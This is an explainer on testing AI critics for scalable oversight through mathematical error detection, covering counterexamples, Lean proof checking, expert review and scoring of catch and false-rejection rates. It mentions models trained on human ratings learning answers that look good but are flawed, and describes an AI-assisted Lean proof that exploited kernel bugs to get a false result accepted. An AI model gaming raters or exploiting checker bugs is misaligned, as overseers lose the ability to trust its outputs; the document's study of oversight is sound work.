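# Mathematical error detection as a test of AI-assisted oversight

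## What is AI-assisted oversight, and why test it on mathematics?

AI-assisted oversight is the use of an AI system to help people judge work that they cannot reliably judge on their own. The work may be a computer program, medical advice or a mathematical proof, and it may come from a person or another AI system. AI-assisted oversight is one kind of scalable oversight, a wider set of methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) called for supervision that keeps working after AI systems match or pass human performance.

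AI-assisted oversight is needed partly because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. Training does not penalize mistakes that the raters overlook. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warned that a model trained this way could learn to give answers that look good to the rater but are systematically flawed.

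### Critics, judges and ground truth

In AI-assisted oversight, a critic is an AI system that looks for flaws in a piece of work and reports them. The judge, usually a person but sometimes another model, gives the final verdict, with or without the critic's help. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 worked solutions to mathematics problems, and one of these solutions shows how the two roles work together.

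The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution, which a language model wrote, subtracts 360 and correctly replaces 568° with 208°. It then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and ends at n = 28. A reader who last met cosines at school may well let that pass. Suppose a critic reports that the rule lacks a minus sign, since cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The judge can settle the matter with a pocket calculator: cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos 28° is about +0.88. (The right answer is 152.)

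In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Leike (2023) based the case for critics on this difference in effort. In his example, finding a bug in a large program is slow, but checking it is quick once somebody names the line and an input that makes the program fail. He acknowledged exceptions, such as cryptography, and said that some bugs need a test case so complicated that the judge needs help with the test case too.

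The difference in effort helps only with the flaws that the critic reports. If it reports none, the judge cannot tell whether the work is sound or the critic missed a flaw. To interpret that result, the judge needs to know how often this critic misses flaws in work of this kind. The judge also needs to know how often the critic objects to sound work, because a person with little expertise may not recognize that a confident objection is wrong. Leike called the question of when to trust the assistant a core open part of his plan.

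To obtain such numbers, testers need the ground truth, the settled answer to whether a claim or proof is correct. Sometimes they can get it from a verifier, a procedure that settles correctness without judgement, as the calculator did above. Some researchers also call an AI critic a verifier, but a critic can be wrong about a proof in a way that a correctly executed calculation cannot.

Much of the work people would like to hand to AI systems is what researchers call fuzzy, meaning it has no clear, checkable standard of success. Examples in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* include judging which of two replies is less offensive and determining whether an AI agent harmed a person during a long series of actions. On fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness", according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*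 (2026).

This makes critics hardest to test where people would most like to use them. Leike wanted test tasks that come from real work, that people cannot judge directly, and for which the testers know the truth. He pointed out that tasks meeting the first two conditions usually fail the third. Mathematics is one field that can meet all three, because the truth about a hard claim often comes out later, independently of the critic.

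### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still unresolved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). A proof is a chain of logical deductions that starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and ends at the statement being proved.

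Mathematicians seldom write out every step of a proof. *Mathematics for Computer Science* (2010), an MIT textbook, puts a formal proof of 2 + 2 = 4 from the standard axioms at more than 20,000 steps. Ordinary proofs skip whatever the author considers routine, and the author can be wrong about that. The textbook's example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians produced many wrong proofs of it, and one stood for ten years in the late nineteenth century before anyone found the mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, so a flaw in a proof does not settle whether the claim is true.

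A counterexample is a case in which the claim fails. It refutes the claim and every proof of it, even if nobody has found the bad step.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks proofs mechanically. Someone writes the claim and the argument in the software's formal language, and a small core program, called the kernel, accepts or rejects the result. This makes the kernel a verifier, but only for the formal statement, which may differ in meaning from the claim the author intended.

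### A refutation worked by hand

The opening pages of *Mathematics for Computer Science* discuss the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0, and the first values of n support it.

| n | n² + n + 41 | Prime? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | yes |
| 1 | 43 | yes |
| 2 | 47 | yes |
| 3 | 53 | yes |
| 20 | 461 | yes |
| 39 | 1601 | yes |
| 40 | 1681 = 41 × 41 | no |

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41², so the claim that it gives a prime for every whole number n is false.

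The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Someone looking for a counterexample by hand would work through forty prime values, then try dividing 1681 by the twelve primes up to 37 before finding that 41 divides it. Someone given the hint "try n = 40 and divide by 41" needs only one multiplication to check it, so the hint is useful even if it comes from a critic with a poor record.

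Writing the expression as n(n + 1) + 41 gives a shorter way to find the counterexample. At n = 40 it equals 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41. The claim also fails at every positive multiple of 41, because putting n = 41k gives 41(41k² + k + 1), which is divisible by 41. The claim therefore fails infinitely often, but a person who counts up from zero meets no failure in the first forty trials. If they stop at thirty, they can truthfully report that they found no flaw, but this does not settle whether the claim is true.

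Some false conjectures survive far more than forty trials. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture 218 years later. One counterexample is a = 95800, b = 217519, c = 414560, d = 422481, which any computer can confirm at once. The equation 313(x³ + y³) = z³ also has solutions in positive whole numbers, but the smallest has more than 1,000 digits, too large to find by trying cases in order.

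*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when people who question an AI system about a claim can count a passed check as evidence. Its example is an organiser who must decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and she checks one at random, a bad schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J. With J = 20, a bad schedule has less than a 5% chance of passing 60 independent random checks. The forty successes above come with no such guarantee, because nobody can draw a case evenly at random from all the whole numbers.

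An AI critic that reads a long proof and reports no flaws is in the same position as the person counting upwards. The structure of the task gives no figure like 1/J for the chance that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one, so someone has to measure it.

### How the test works

To measure whether a critic helps a judge, testers collect claims or proofs whose truth is either hidden from both or not yet known to anyone. The critic reports what it finds, and the judge gives a verdict. The testers also collect verdicts from judges who work without the critic. They record the reports and verdicts before the truth is revealed. Once somebody finds a counterexample, a kernel accepts a formal proof, or experts confirm or reject the argument, the testers compare both sets of verdicts with the result.

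Suppose the item is the claim about n² + n + 41. If the critic returns n = 40, the judge does the multiplication and rejects the claim, and the testers record a catch. If the critic reports no flaw and the judge accepts the claim, they record a miss. The test must also include sound items, because otherwise a critic that rejected everything would get a perfect score. One suitable item is "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39", which is true and looks nearly the same as the false claim. If the critic rejects it, the testers record a false rejection. They compute the critic's error rates from the counts of these outcomes.

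In practice this claim would be a poor test item, because a language model has probably been trained on textbooks that refute it. Leaving the truth out of the prompt is not enough to hide it. A claim that was still open when the critic gave its verdict is a much safer test item.

Testers who cannot wait to find out whether an answer is correct can plant an error, so that they know about it from the start. Leike recommended a method that he credited to William Saunders, in which testers introduce a subtle flaw into a real answer and show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, giving only some of them AI help. Planted errors may differ from those that people make unknowingly. A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might learn to recognise the tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike conceded that removing such cues could be quite difficult.

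Expert labels are a third source of truth, but they take a lot of labour even in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level expertise to mark the first wrong step in solutions by twelve open-source models. The annotators hesitated so much over the competition problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Each label needed agreement from three annotators, out of at most five, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. The remaining solutions probably lean towards the clearer cases.

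A test of critics has to score the argument as well as the result, so they could not have saved labour by checking final answers alone. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step for a set of grade-school problems, and 51.8% did for the hardest set, which had Olympiad-level problems.

### History

The idea of setting AI systems against each other before a human judge goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. A person may be unable to judge an AI's answer, and a second system could point out its flaws, but those criticisms might also be flawed. They therefore proposed a game in which two systems take turns making short statements and a person picks the one that gave the most true, useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they left to be tested by experiment.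 By analogy with complexity theory, a judge who can only check single answers can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. A judge of perfectly played debates could settle problems in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is much larger. Bowman and colleagues worked on measurement, using Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal of "sandwiching", in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do but less than experts, and the experts score the outcome only at the end. In Bowman and colleagues' own trial, an answer key stood in for the experts. On specialised exam questions, participants scored 57% alone, the model scored at best 66%, and the two together scored 75%, with four participants counted per task. Pooled answers with 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, were right 81% of the time.

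Researchers developed model-written critiques alongside debate. Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of texts, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to computer code and paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in it, so that raters could compare each critique with a known error. Their critic caught many more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. It also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with the critic did this less often than the critic alone. By then, tests of debate on reading questions had given mixed results. Debates of one or two turns brought judges no significant gain in 2022, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported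 an improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a further gain later in 2024, and Zheng and colleagues went on to test critics on mathematics.

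## How does the truth about a mathematical claim come out, and how far can it be trusted?

McAleese and colleagues could score their critic immediately because their contractors had planted the bugs. Nobody plants the errors in a new research paper, so testers have to wait until mathematicians settle the matter. Mathematicians may recompute a counterexample, check a formal proof with a proof assistant, or ask experts to read the argument. Sometimes the author admits a mistake, or other people use the result and find that it holds or fails. These methods take different lengths of time and don't all settle the same question. A true claim can have a bad proof, so a tester who confuses the truth of a claim with the validity of its proof will score critics wrongly.

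### Recomputing a counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps. In three variables, such a map takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. The map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its partial derivatives, gives the factor by which the map stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, a second map can undo the first one locally. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the first one everywhere.

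Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable case in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller the general one in 1939, as SciTechDaily recounts. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among the mathematicians who claimed proofs, all of which contained subtle errors. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* gives the map (*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026) as:

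f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who wants to check the refutation has to show that two different points land in the same place and that the determinant never changes. The first part needs only a pencil. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. This gives:

f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

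f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The points (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4) also map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Because three points map to the same one, the map has no inverse.

The determinant takes longer. At (0, 0, −1/4) the matrix of partial derivatives has the rows (0, 0, 1), (−3/4, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and its determinant is −2. One point proves little, because the conjecture is about maps whose determinant has the same value everywhere. The checker therefore keeps x, y and z as letters, works out nine partial derivatives and multiplies out the determinant. Nearly everything cancels. The terms containing z², for example, are:

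−18x⁵y(1 + xy)³ + 9x⁴(1 + xy)⁴ + 18x⁵y(1 + xy)³ − 9x⁴(1 + xy)⁴ = 0

The terms in z cancel as well, and what remains is −2. A computer algebra program does all of this in a moment.

A second way to finish the check doesn't need the three points. No component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials, and *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) uses this fact to search for counterexamples. Here f₃ is x times (2 − 3xy − x²z), so the map is not invertible. Since its determinant is constant, it refutes the conjecture.

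The calculation disproves the conjecture for three variables. This extends to any larger number, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable case, which experts mostly care about, is still open, according to Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The calculation also does not explain why the map exists. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of further examples a day after Alpöge's post, and Speyer with a geometric explanation three days after that.

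Liu records a verification of the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, within a day. Finding it took 87 years from Keller's statement, and a tester waiting for a counterexample cannot know whether anyone will ever find one.

The refutation means every claimed proof of the conjecture in three or more variables is flawed, including any that a critic has accepted, so critics can be scored on those proofs. It does not settle whether a claimed proof of the two-variable case alone is flawed.

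### What a proof assistant certifies

A counterexample can only show that a claim is false. Showing that a claim about infinitely many cases is true requires a proof, and a proof assistant gives the strictest check of a proof. When its kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file, provided the kernel works correctly.

Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or assume extra axioms, but a tester can easily close both loopholes by searching the finished proof for them. LeanEval, a public leaderboard for formal proofs, accepts only submissions that add no axioms, and it runs them in an isolated environment.

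Formal proof used to be very slow, but AI systems have changed this. In 2008 the mathematician Thomas Hales gave the standard estimate as one week of human labour per printed page of textbook mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) states the main results of fifty recent papers in Lean, without proofs. Writing the statements alone took ten months. They went live on LeanEval on 17 August 2026, and by 2 October outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for forty of the fifty.

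Those fifty were easier to state. Browning and colleagues rated all 207 papers the journal published in the period on a scale of 1 to 5 for how hard the main theorem would be to write down. They formalised 36 of the 40 papers rated 1 and none of the 74 rated 4 or 5. In fields such as symplectic geometry, Lean's mathematical library lacks the definitions that theorems need, so formal proof cannot yet supply labels there, however good the prover is. A test set whose labels all come from Lean is therefore skewed towards combinatorics and number theory.

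### A kernel that accepted a false proof

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. The conjecture is still open. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut Kumar's file down to a short proof of "False", the statement that is false by definition. Every statement follows from "False", so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can accept a proof of anything. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after his report and released the corrected version the same day.

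The cause was a missing check in the kernel. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some of the arguments from its working copy before examining them, so a malformed argument could pass unnoticed. Lean's ordinary front end does examine these arguments, so a proof could exploit the bug only through a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura called it an implementation bug and saw no flaw in the theory behind Lean.

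A second checker should have caught this. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, did examine the right place. But it had a bug in a different part of the program, and Kumar's proof exploited both that bug and the official kernel's. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and the fix was a week old, so the current version would have rejected the proof while the previous one accepted it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same defect as the official kernel because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the official code.

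The defect also got past comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest, according to the notes to the repair (Lean, 2026). Six days before that repair, Lean (2026) had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's notes of 10 August list several more kernel fixes, including one for another bug that affected users of comparator (Lean, 2026).

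An honest mathematician is unlikely to trigger a bug like this one by accident, because doing so takes a program that bypasses the front end. An AI system searching for anything the checker will accept might well find it. Testers can rerun the saved proof file, which they can't do with a human referee's judgment. A label from July 2026 needs a fresh run on a repaired kernel and on an up-to-date, independently written checker.

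### The wrong statement, correctly proved

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement it receives. Suppose somebody formalises Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number is the sum of two primes" and forgets the words "above 2". The formal statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A proof assistant would rightly accept a one-line disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. A mismatch between a formal statement and the claim it should express is called a misformalisation.

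These mistakes are common. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems in Lean, held 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and that its maintainers had by then merged 511 corrections of misformalisations. These figures don't give an error rate, because one statement may have needed several corrections and nobody knows how many wrong statements remain. Care doesn't prevent every mistake. An AI audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements that Browning's team had written by hand and already reviewed.

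Part of the difficulty is that authors write for experts and leave conventions unstated, for example that a function is measurable, or which of several definitions of a "solution" to a differential equation they mean. Sometimes the team had to ask them what they had intended. So the person who compares the formal statement with the claim has to know the field and exercise judgement. A verifier was supposed to make this unnecessary. It doesn't, but it leaves much less to judge. For a theorem with a thousand-line proof, a person may need to read only twenty lines of statement and the definitions behind them.

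The definitions can still be complex, as in the formal disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Connes conjectured that any infinite group of a certain kind (an ICC group with property (T)) is determined by its group von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators built from the group. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a disproof as one of ten results by an internal model, all with Lean proofs. To rely on the Lean proof, a reader must accept that the file's definitions of these notions match the ones mathematicians use.

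Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish between the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement advertised in the announcement. A kernel check covers only the proposition in Lean. They reviewed reports from their own project's archive, so their audit is not an outside judgement. The archive holds only one report on the Connes disproof, which is favourable.

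Zhou, working independently and at about the same time, constructed two different groups of the required kind with the same algebra. This pair is enough to refute the conjecture, so the refutation no longer depends on OpenAI's formal statement. It does not confirm OpenAI's stronger theorem, which gives an infinite family of such groups. Zhou also disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so both results involved AI, although they are independent of each other.

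A tester could therefore safely label the claim "Connes's rigidity conjecture is true" as false. The label for OpenAI's stronger theorem still depends on its Lean proof and that single report.

### The right theorem by a different proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. An open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth, in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on a fluid initially at rest. OpenAI presented it as a proof of statements "C" and "D" in the official description of the problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that description, told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". Liu's notes are more reserved and distinguish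 OpenAI's forced version from the unforced Millennium Problem.

The Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long, according to Liu. OpenAI says that producing and checking it took a further 17 hours with the model GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Human review is slower, and mathematicians were apparently still examining the 166-page paper after Lean had confirmed the result, judging by Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

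Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen then compared the two documents line by line in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they contain different arguments. At one stage, the written proof takes out the fourth power of a cut-off function (a function that confines the calculation to a bounded region), while the Lean proof takes out the second power. The written proof also uses a published result that the Lean proof does not. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a bound that differs from the written one, and the final theorem does not appear to need it.

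Liu describes this as a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. But the differences above are all in the argument, and an error in one document's argument need not affect the other document. If the formal statement is right and the kernel works, the theorem is true. The written proof could still be wrong, because no machine has checked it.

Suppose an AI critic reads the 166 pages and objects to a step that the Lean proof avoids. A tester who relies on Lean's acceptance of the theorem would score the objection as a false rejection, even though the critic might be right. Testers can use a Lean proof as a label for a written proof only if somebody has confirmed that the two follow the same steps.

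### Experts, authors and later users

Expert readers still label most mathematics as correct or incorrect. They can judge the written argument, even in fields that Lean does not yet cover, but their verdicts are much less uniform than a kernel's.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI systems ten lemmas from their own current research to prove, in a test called First Proof. Liu reports that expert reviewers judged about five of the solutions by OpenAI's internal model to be correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six by Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia. A majority verdict is less conclusive than a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki note that OpenAI at first considered one of its own attempts likely to be correct, but reassessed it after criticism from experts and others.

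The reports on OpenAI's ten results show how experts can differ without anyone being wrong. Two reviewers read the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Neither confirmed an error, yet one asked for minor changes and the other for a major revision, because several analytic steps were too compressed for a reader to check. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error, an unresolved gap and a derivation that the author merely left out. A tester who labels such a chapter "sound" or "flawed" is giving an answer that the reviews don't support.

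Objections can be wrong too. In an early report on another chapter, a reviewer objected to what looked like a reversed condition. The reasoning was valid for the formula in the extracted text, but the software that extracted it from the PDF had lost a bar over one symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewer withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Any test that feeds extracted text to a critic can produce the same error, and the fault is then in the test set.

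Expert confirmation can take months or years. On 23 August 2026 Alpöge posted a 108-page construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question Heinz Hopf had asked in 1947. An internal version of Claude had produced the construction under Alpöge's direction, and Boris Alexeev formalised the proof in Lean. In November Liu said that experts found it plausible but were still checking it. In a slower case, an incorrect proof of the four-colour theorem stood for about a decade.

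An author's admission of an error is strong evidence of a flaw, since authors have reason to defend their work. Admissions can come quickly. OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 led to three withdrawals and fourteen revisions within days. A withdrawal over a wrong sign is easy to label. A revision is harder to label because it may repair a substantial error, meaning one that invalidates the proof, or only fill in a step. When an author makes no correction, it may be because they checked and found no error or because they never checked.

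Later use gives a different kind of evidence, and its strength depends on what later authors do with the result. The best example among OpenAI's ten results concerns the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. OpenAI's theorem states that it is hard to compute even an approximate answer within a factor of n^(1/400) of the best one, where n is the dimension. Song soon proved hardness for a factor of n^(1/8−ε), for small positive ε. This factor allows a much cruder answer, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, as long as both use the same definitions and assumptions. OpenAI's theorem would then be true even if its own proof were wrong.

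Other follow-ups give a tester less evidence about whether a proof is correct. Two papers reused the mechanism of OpenAI's construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of infinite group that nobody had been able to exhibit. Their authors must have understood the mechanism well enough to build on it, but they did not check every line. A paper by Liu on Ehrhart's conjecture settles when equality holds, which is a separate question and does not resolve the disputed steps in OpenAI's proof. The reference site MathWorld added many of the results to its entries within weeks, which shows only that people had noticed them.

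All of this happened within about six weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Famous results attract that kind of attention, but it may be years before anyone relies on an ordinary theorem heavily enough to find an error in it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers. The zeta function governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had found a proof while working with Claude, and that the method extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to Liu, Alpöge published the proof as a Lean formalisation, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper.

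Liu's notes from the same month mention no independent check of the proof. On that evidence, the proof has been announced but is not yet settled, so testers should treat the hypothesis as open.

If the kernel is sound, nobody needs to read all 17 million lines, which would take more than 46 years at a thousand lines a day. The remaining work is to run the file on a repaired kernel and on a separately written checker, to confirm that it adds no axioms, and to have number theorists read the final statement together with the definitions it relies on. If any of these checks failed, the hypothesis would still be open, because a faulty formal proof does not make the claim false.

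If all of them succeed, testers will have an excellent label for the claim but still no written proof on which to score a critic. On the same day, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any external force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu reports that they have not released its numerical part and that nobody has independently checked the proof.

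### Which labels are good enough to score a critic

Wrong labels distort the scores of good critics the most. Suppose a critic rejects 80% of flawed proofs and 2% of sound ones, and 5% of the proofs that testers labelled "sound" are in fact flawed. The critic will reject 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.9% of that group, so its false-rejection rate will look almost three times as high as it is. Most of the apparent false alarms are real errors that the testers' sources missed, and a critic that caught no errors would not have its rate inflated in this way.

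How good the label needs to be depends on whether the critic judged a claim or a proof.

| What the label asserts | Good enough | Too weak on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | A counterexample that the testers have recomputed | A formal disproof whose statement nobody has compared with the claim |
| The claim is true | A formal proof that a current kernel and a separately written checker accept, with a statement that experts have read | An announcement of a formal proof |
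| The proof is flawed | A specific false step that the author concedes or that experts confirm in the original document | A revised version, or an objection that nobody has answered |
| The proof is sound | A formal proof that follows the same steps, or expert reports that together cover every step | A formal proof of the same theorem by another argument, or years without complaint |

The last row is the hardest to fill, and few proofs from recent research qualify. Testers can add older theorems that many people have read and taught, but a language model has probably seen those in training.

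Some proofs will have no reliable label when the test ends. Dropping them skews the remaining set towards clear cases, so the critic's score will probably overstate its ability. Testers can instead record the critic's verdict with its date, score it when a label arrives, and correct the score if a checker turns out to have had a bug.

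## How is a critic scored when the truth comes late?

When a label arrives, testers can compare it with the verdict the critic gave months earlier. A proof is either sound or flawed, and the critic either rejected it or passed it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 proofs and rejects 80. Later, 100 of the 1,000 turn out to be flawed, including 60 of the 80 the critic rejected.

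| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic rejects | 60 (catches) | 20 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Critic passes | 40 (misses) | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of flawed proofs that the critic rejected, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound proofs that it rejected, 20 out of 900, or 2.2%. Flag precision is the share of its rejections that were right, 60 out of 80, or 75%. The base rate is the share of proofs submitted for checking that were sound, 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

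Flag precision depends on the share of proofs that are flawed as well as on the critic, so a precision figure means little without that share, called the base rate. If half of the 1,000 proofs had been flawed, this critic would have rejected 300 flawed proofs and about 11 sound ones, for a precision of 96%.

The table counts whole proofs. A critic can reject a flawed proof because of a mistaken objection, and testers who compare only verdicts will count this as a catch. To avoid that, they have to check the reported error as well.

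The four outcomes don't matter equally. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model one AI system that solves problems and another that audits the answers. They give a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone a value of 1, a caught error 0.5, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1. They care about the order more than the exact numbers. Someone searching for a rare discovery might well reverse part of that order, because a false alarm could lead them to discard the only correct proof.

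### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. The critic above scores 94%, but a critic that passed everything would score 90%.

The problem is worse when sound proofs are rare, as they are likely to be when AI systems attempt hard open problems. If 5% of the proofs are sound, a critic that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore first set a limit on the false-rejection rate, such as 5%, and then look for the highest catch rate within it. They also argue against AUROC, a popular alternative that measures how well a critic ranks flawed proofs against sound ones across all thresholds. A critic can have a good AUROC and still do badly at the strict end, where it must reject almost no sound proofs.

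### How many proofs a person still has to read

Nie and colleagues also derive a formula for the labour that a critic leaves to people. Let p be the base rate, C the catch rate and F the false-rejection rate. Out of N proofs, pN are sound, and the critic passes p(1 − F)N of those. The other (1 − p)N are flawed, and it passes (1 − p)(1 − C)N of those. A person reads everything the critic passes, so dividing the total by the number of sound proofs that survive gives:

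proofs read per sound one kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − C) / (p(1 − F))

If 5% of proofs are sound (p = 0.05) and there is no critic, a person reads 20 proofs for each sound one. If a critic wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs and catches 35.9% of flawed ones, then 0.95 × 0.641 / (0.05 × 0.95) = 12.8 flawed proofs get through for each sound one, so the person reads about 13.8 proofs. With a catch rate of 58%, they read about 9.4. Nie and colleagues measured both catch rates on research-level proofs with the same language model, which caught 35.9% as a simple panel of voters and 58% in a procedure that proposes errors and checks each one.

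Even with the better critic, only about 11% of the passed proofs (one in 9.4) are sound, compared with 5% of all proofs. The catch rate would have to reach 95% for half of the passed proofs to be sound.

The load depends heavily on the base rate. In the set that produced these catch rates, 35 of the 94 proofs were sound, and with that mix a person would read 2.1 or 1.7 proofs instead of 13.8 or 9.4, even though the critics are the same. Anyone using the formula on a live stream of proofs has to estimate p, which nobody knows until some labels have arrived.

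The formula also leaves out the sound proofs that the critic rejects. A critic that rejected 95% of flawed proofs and half of the sound ones would cut the load to 2.9 but lose half the discoveries, so the limit on false rejections has to come first.

### Checking only what the critic flagged

The table of 1,000 proofs gives all four counts, but in practice people who use a critic as a referee tend to check only its objections. They would find that 60 of the 80 objections were right and report a precision of 75%. They would not find the 40 flawed proofs among the 920 that they left unchecked. People who use the critic as a filter read only the proofs it passes, so they never see the 20 sound proofs it rejected.

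More analysis of the 80 flagged proofs cannot fix this. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this for any filter that selects items for review. Their argument, applied here, compares the real world with an imaginary one in which every unflagged proof is flawed. The labels on the flagged proofs are identical in both worlds, so a method that uses only those labels must return the same bound in both. That bound is valid in the imaginary world only if it allows for every unflagged proof being flawed.

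Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive examination mainly to patients who tested positive. A review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

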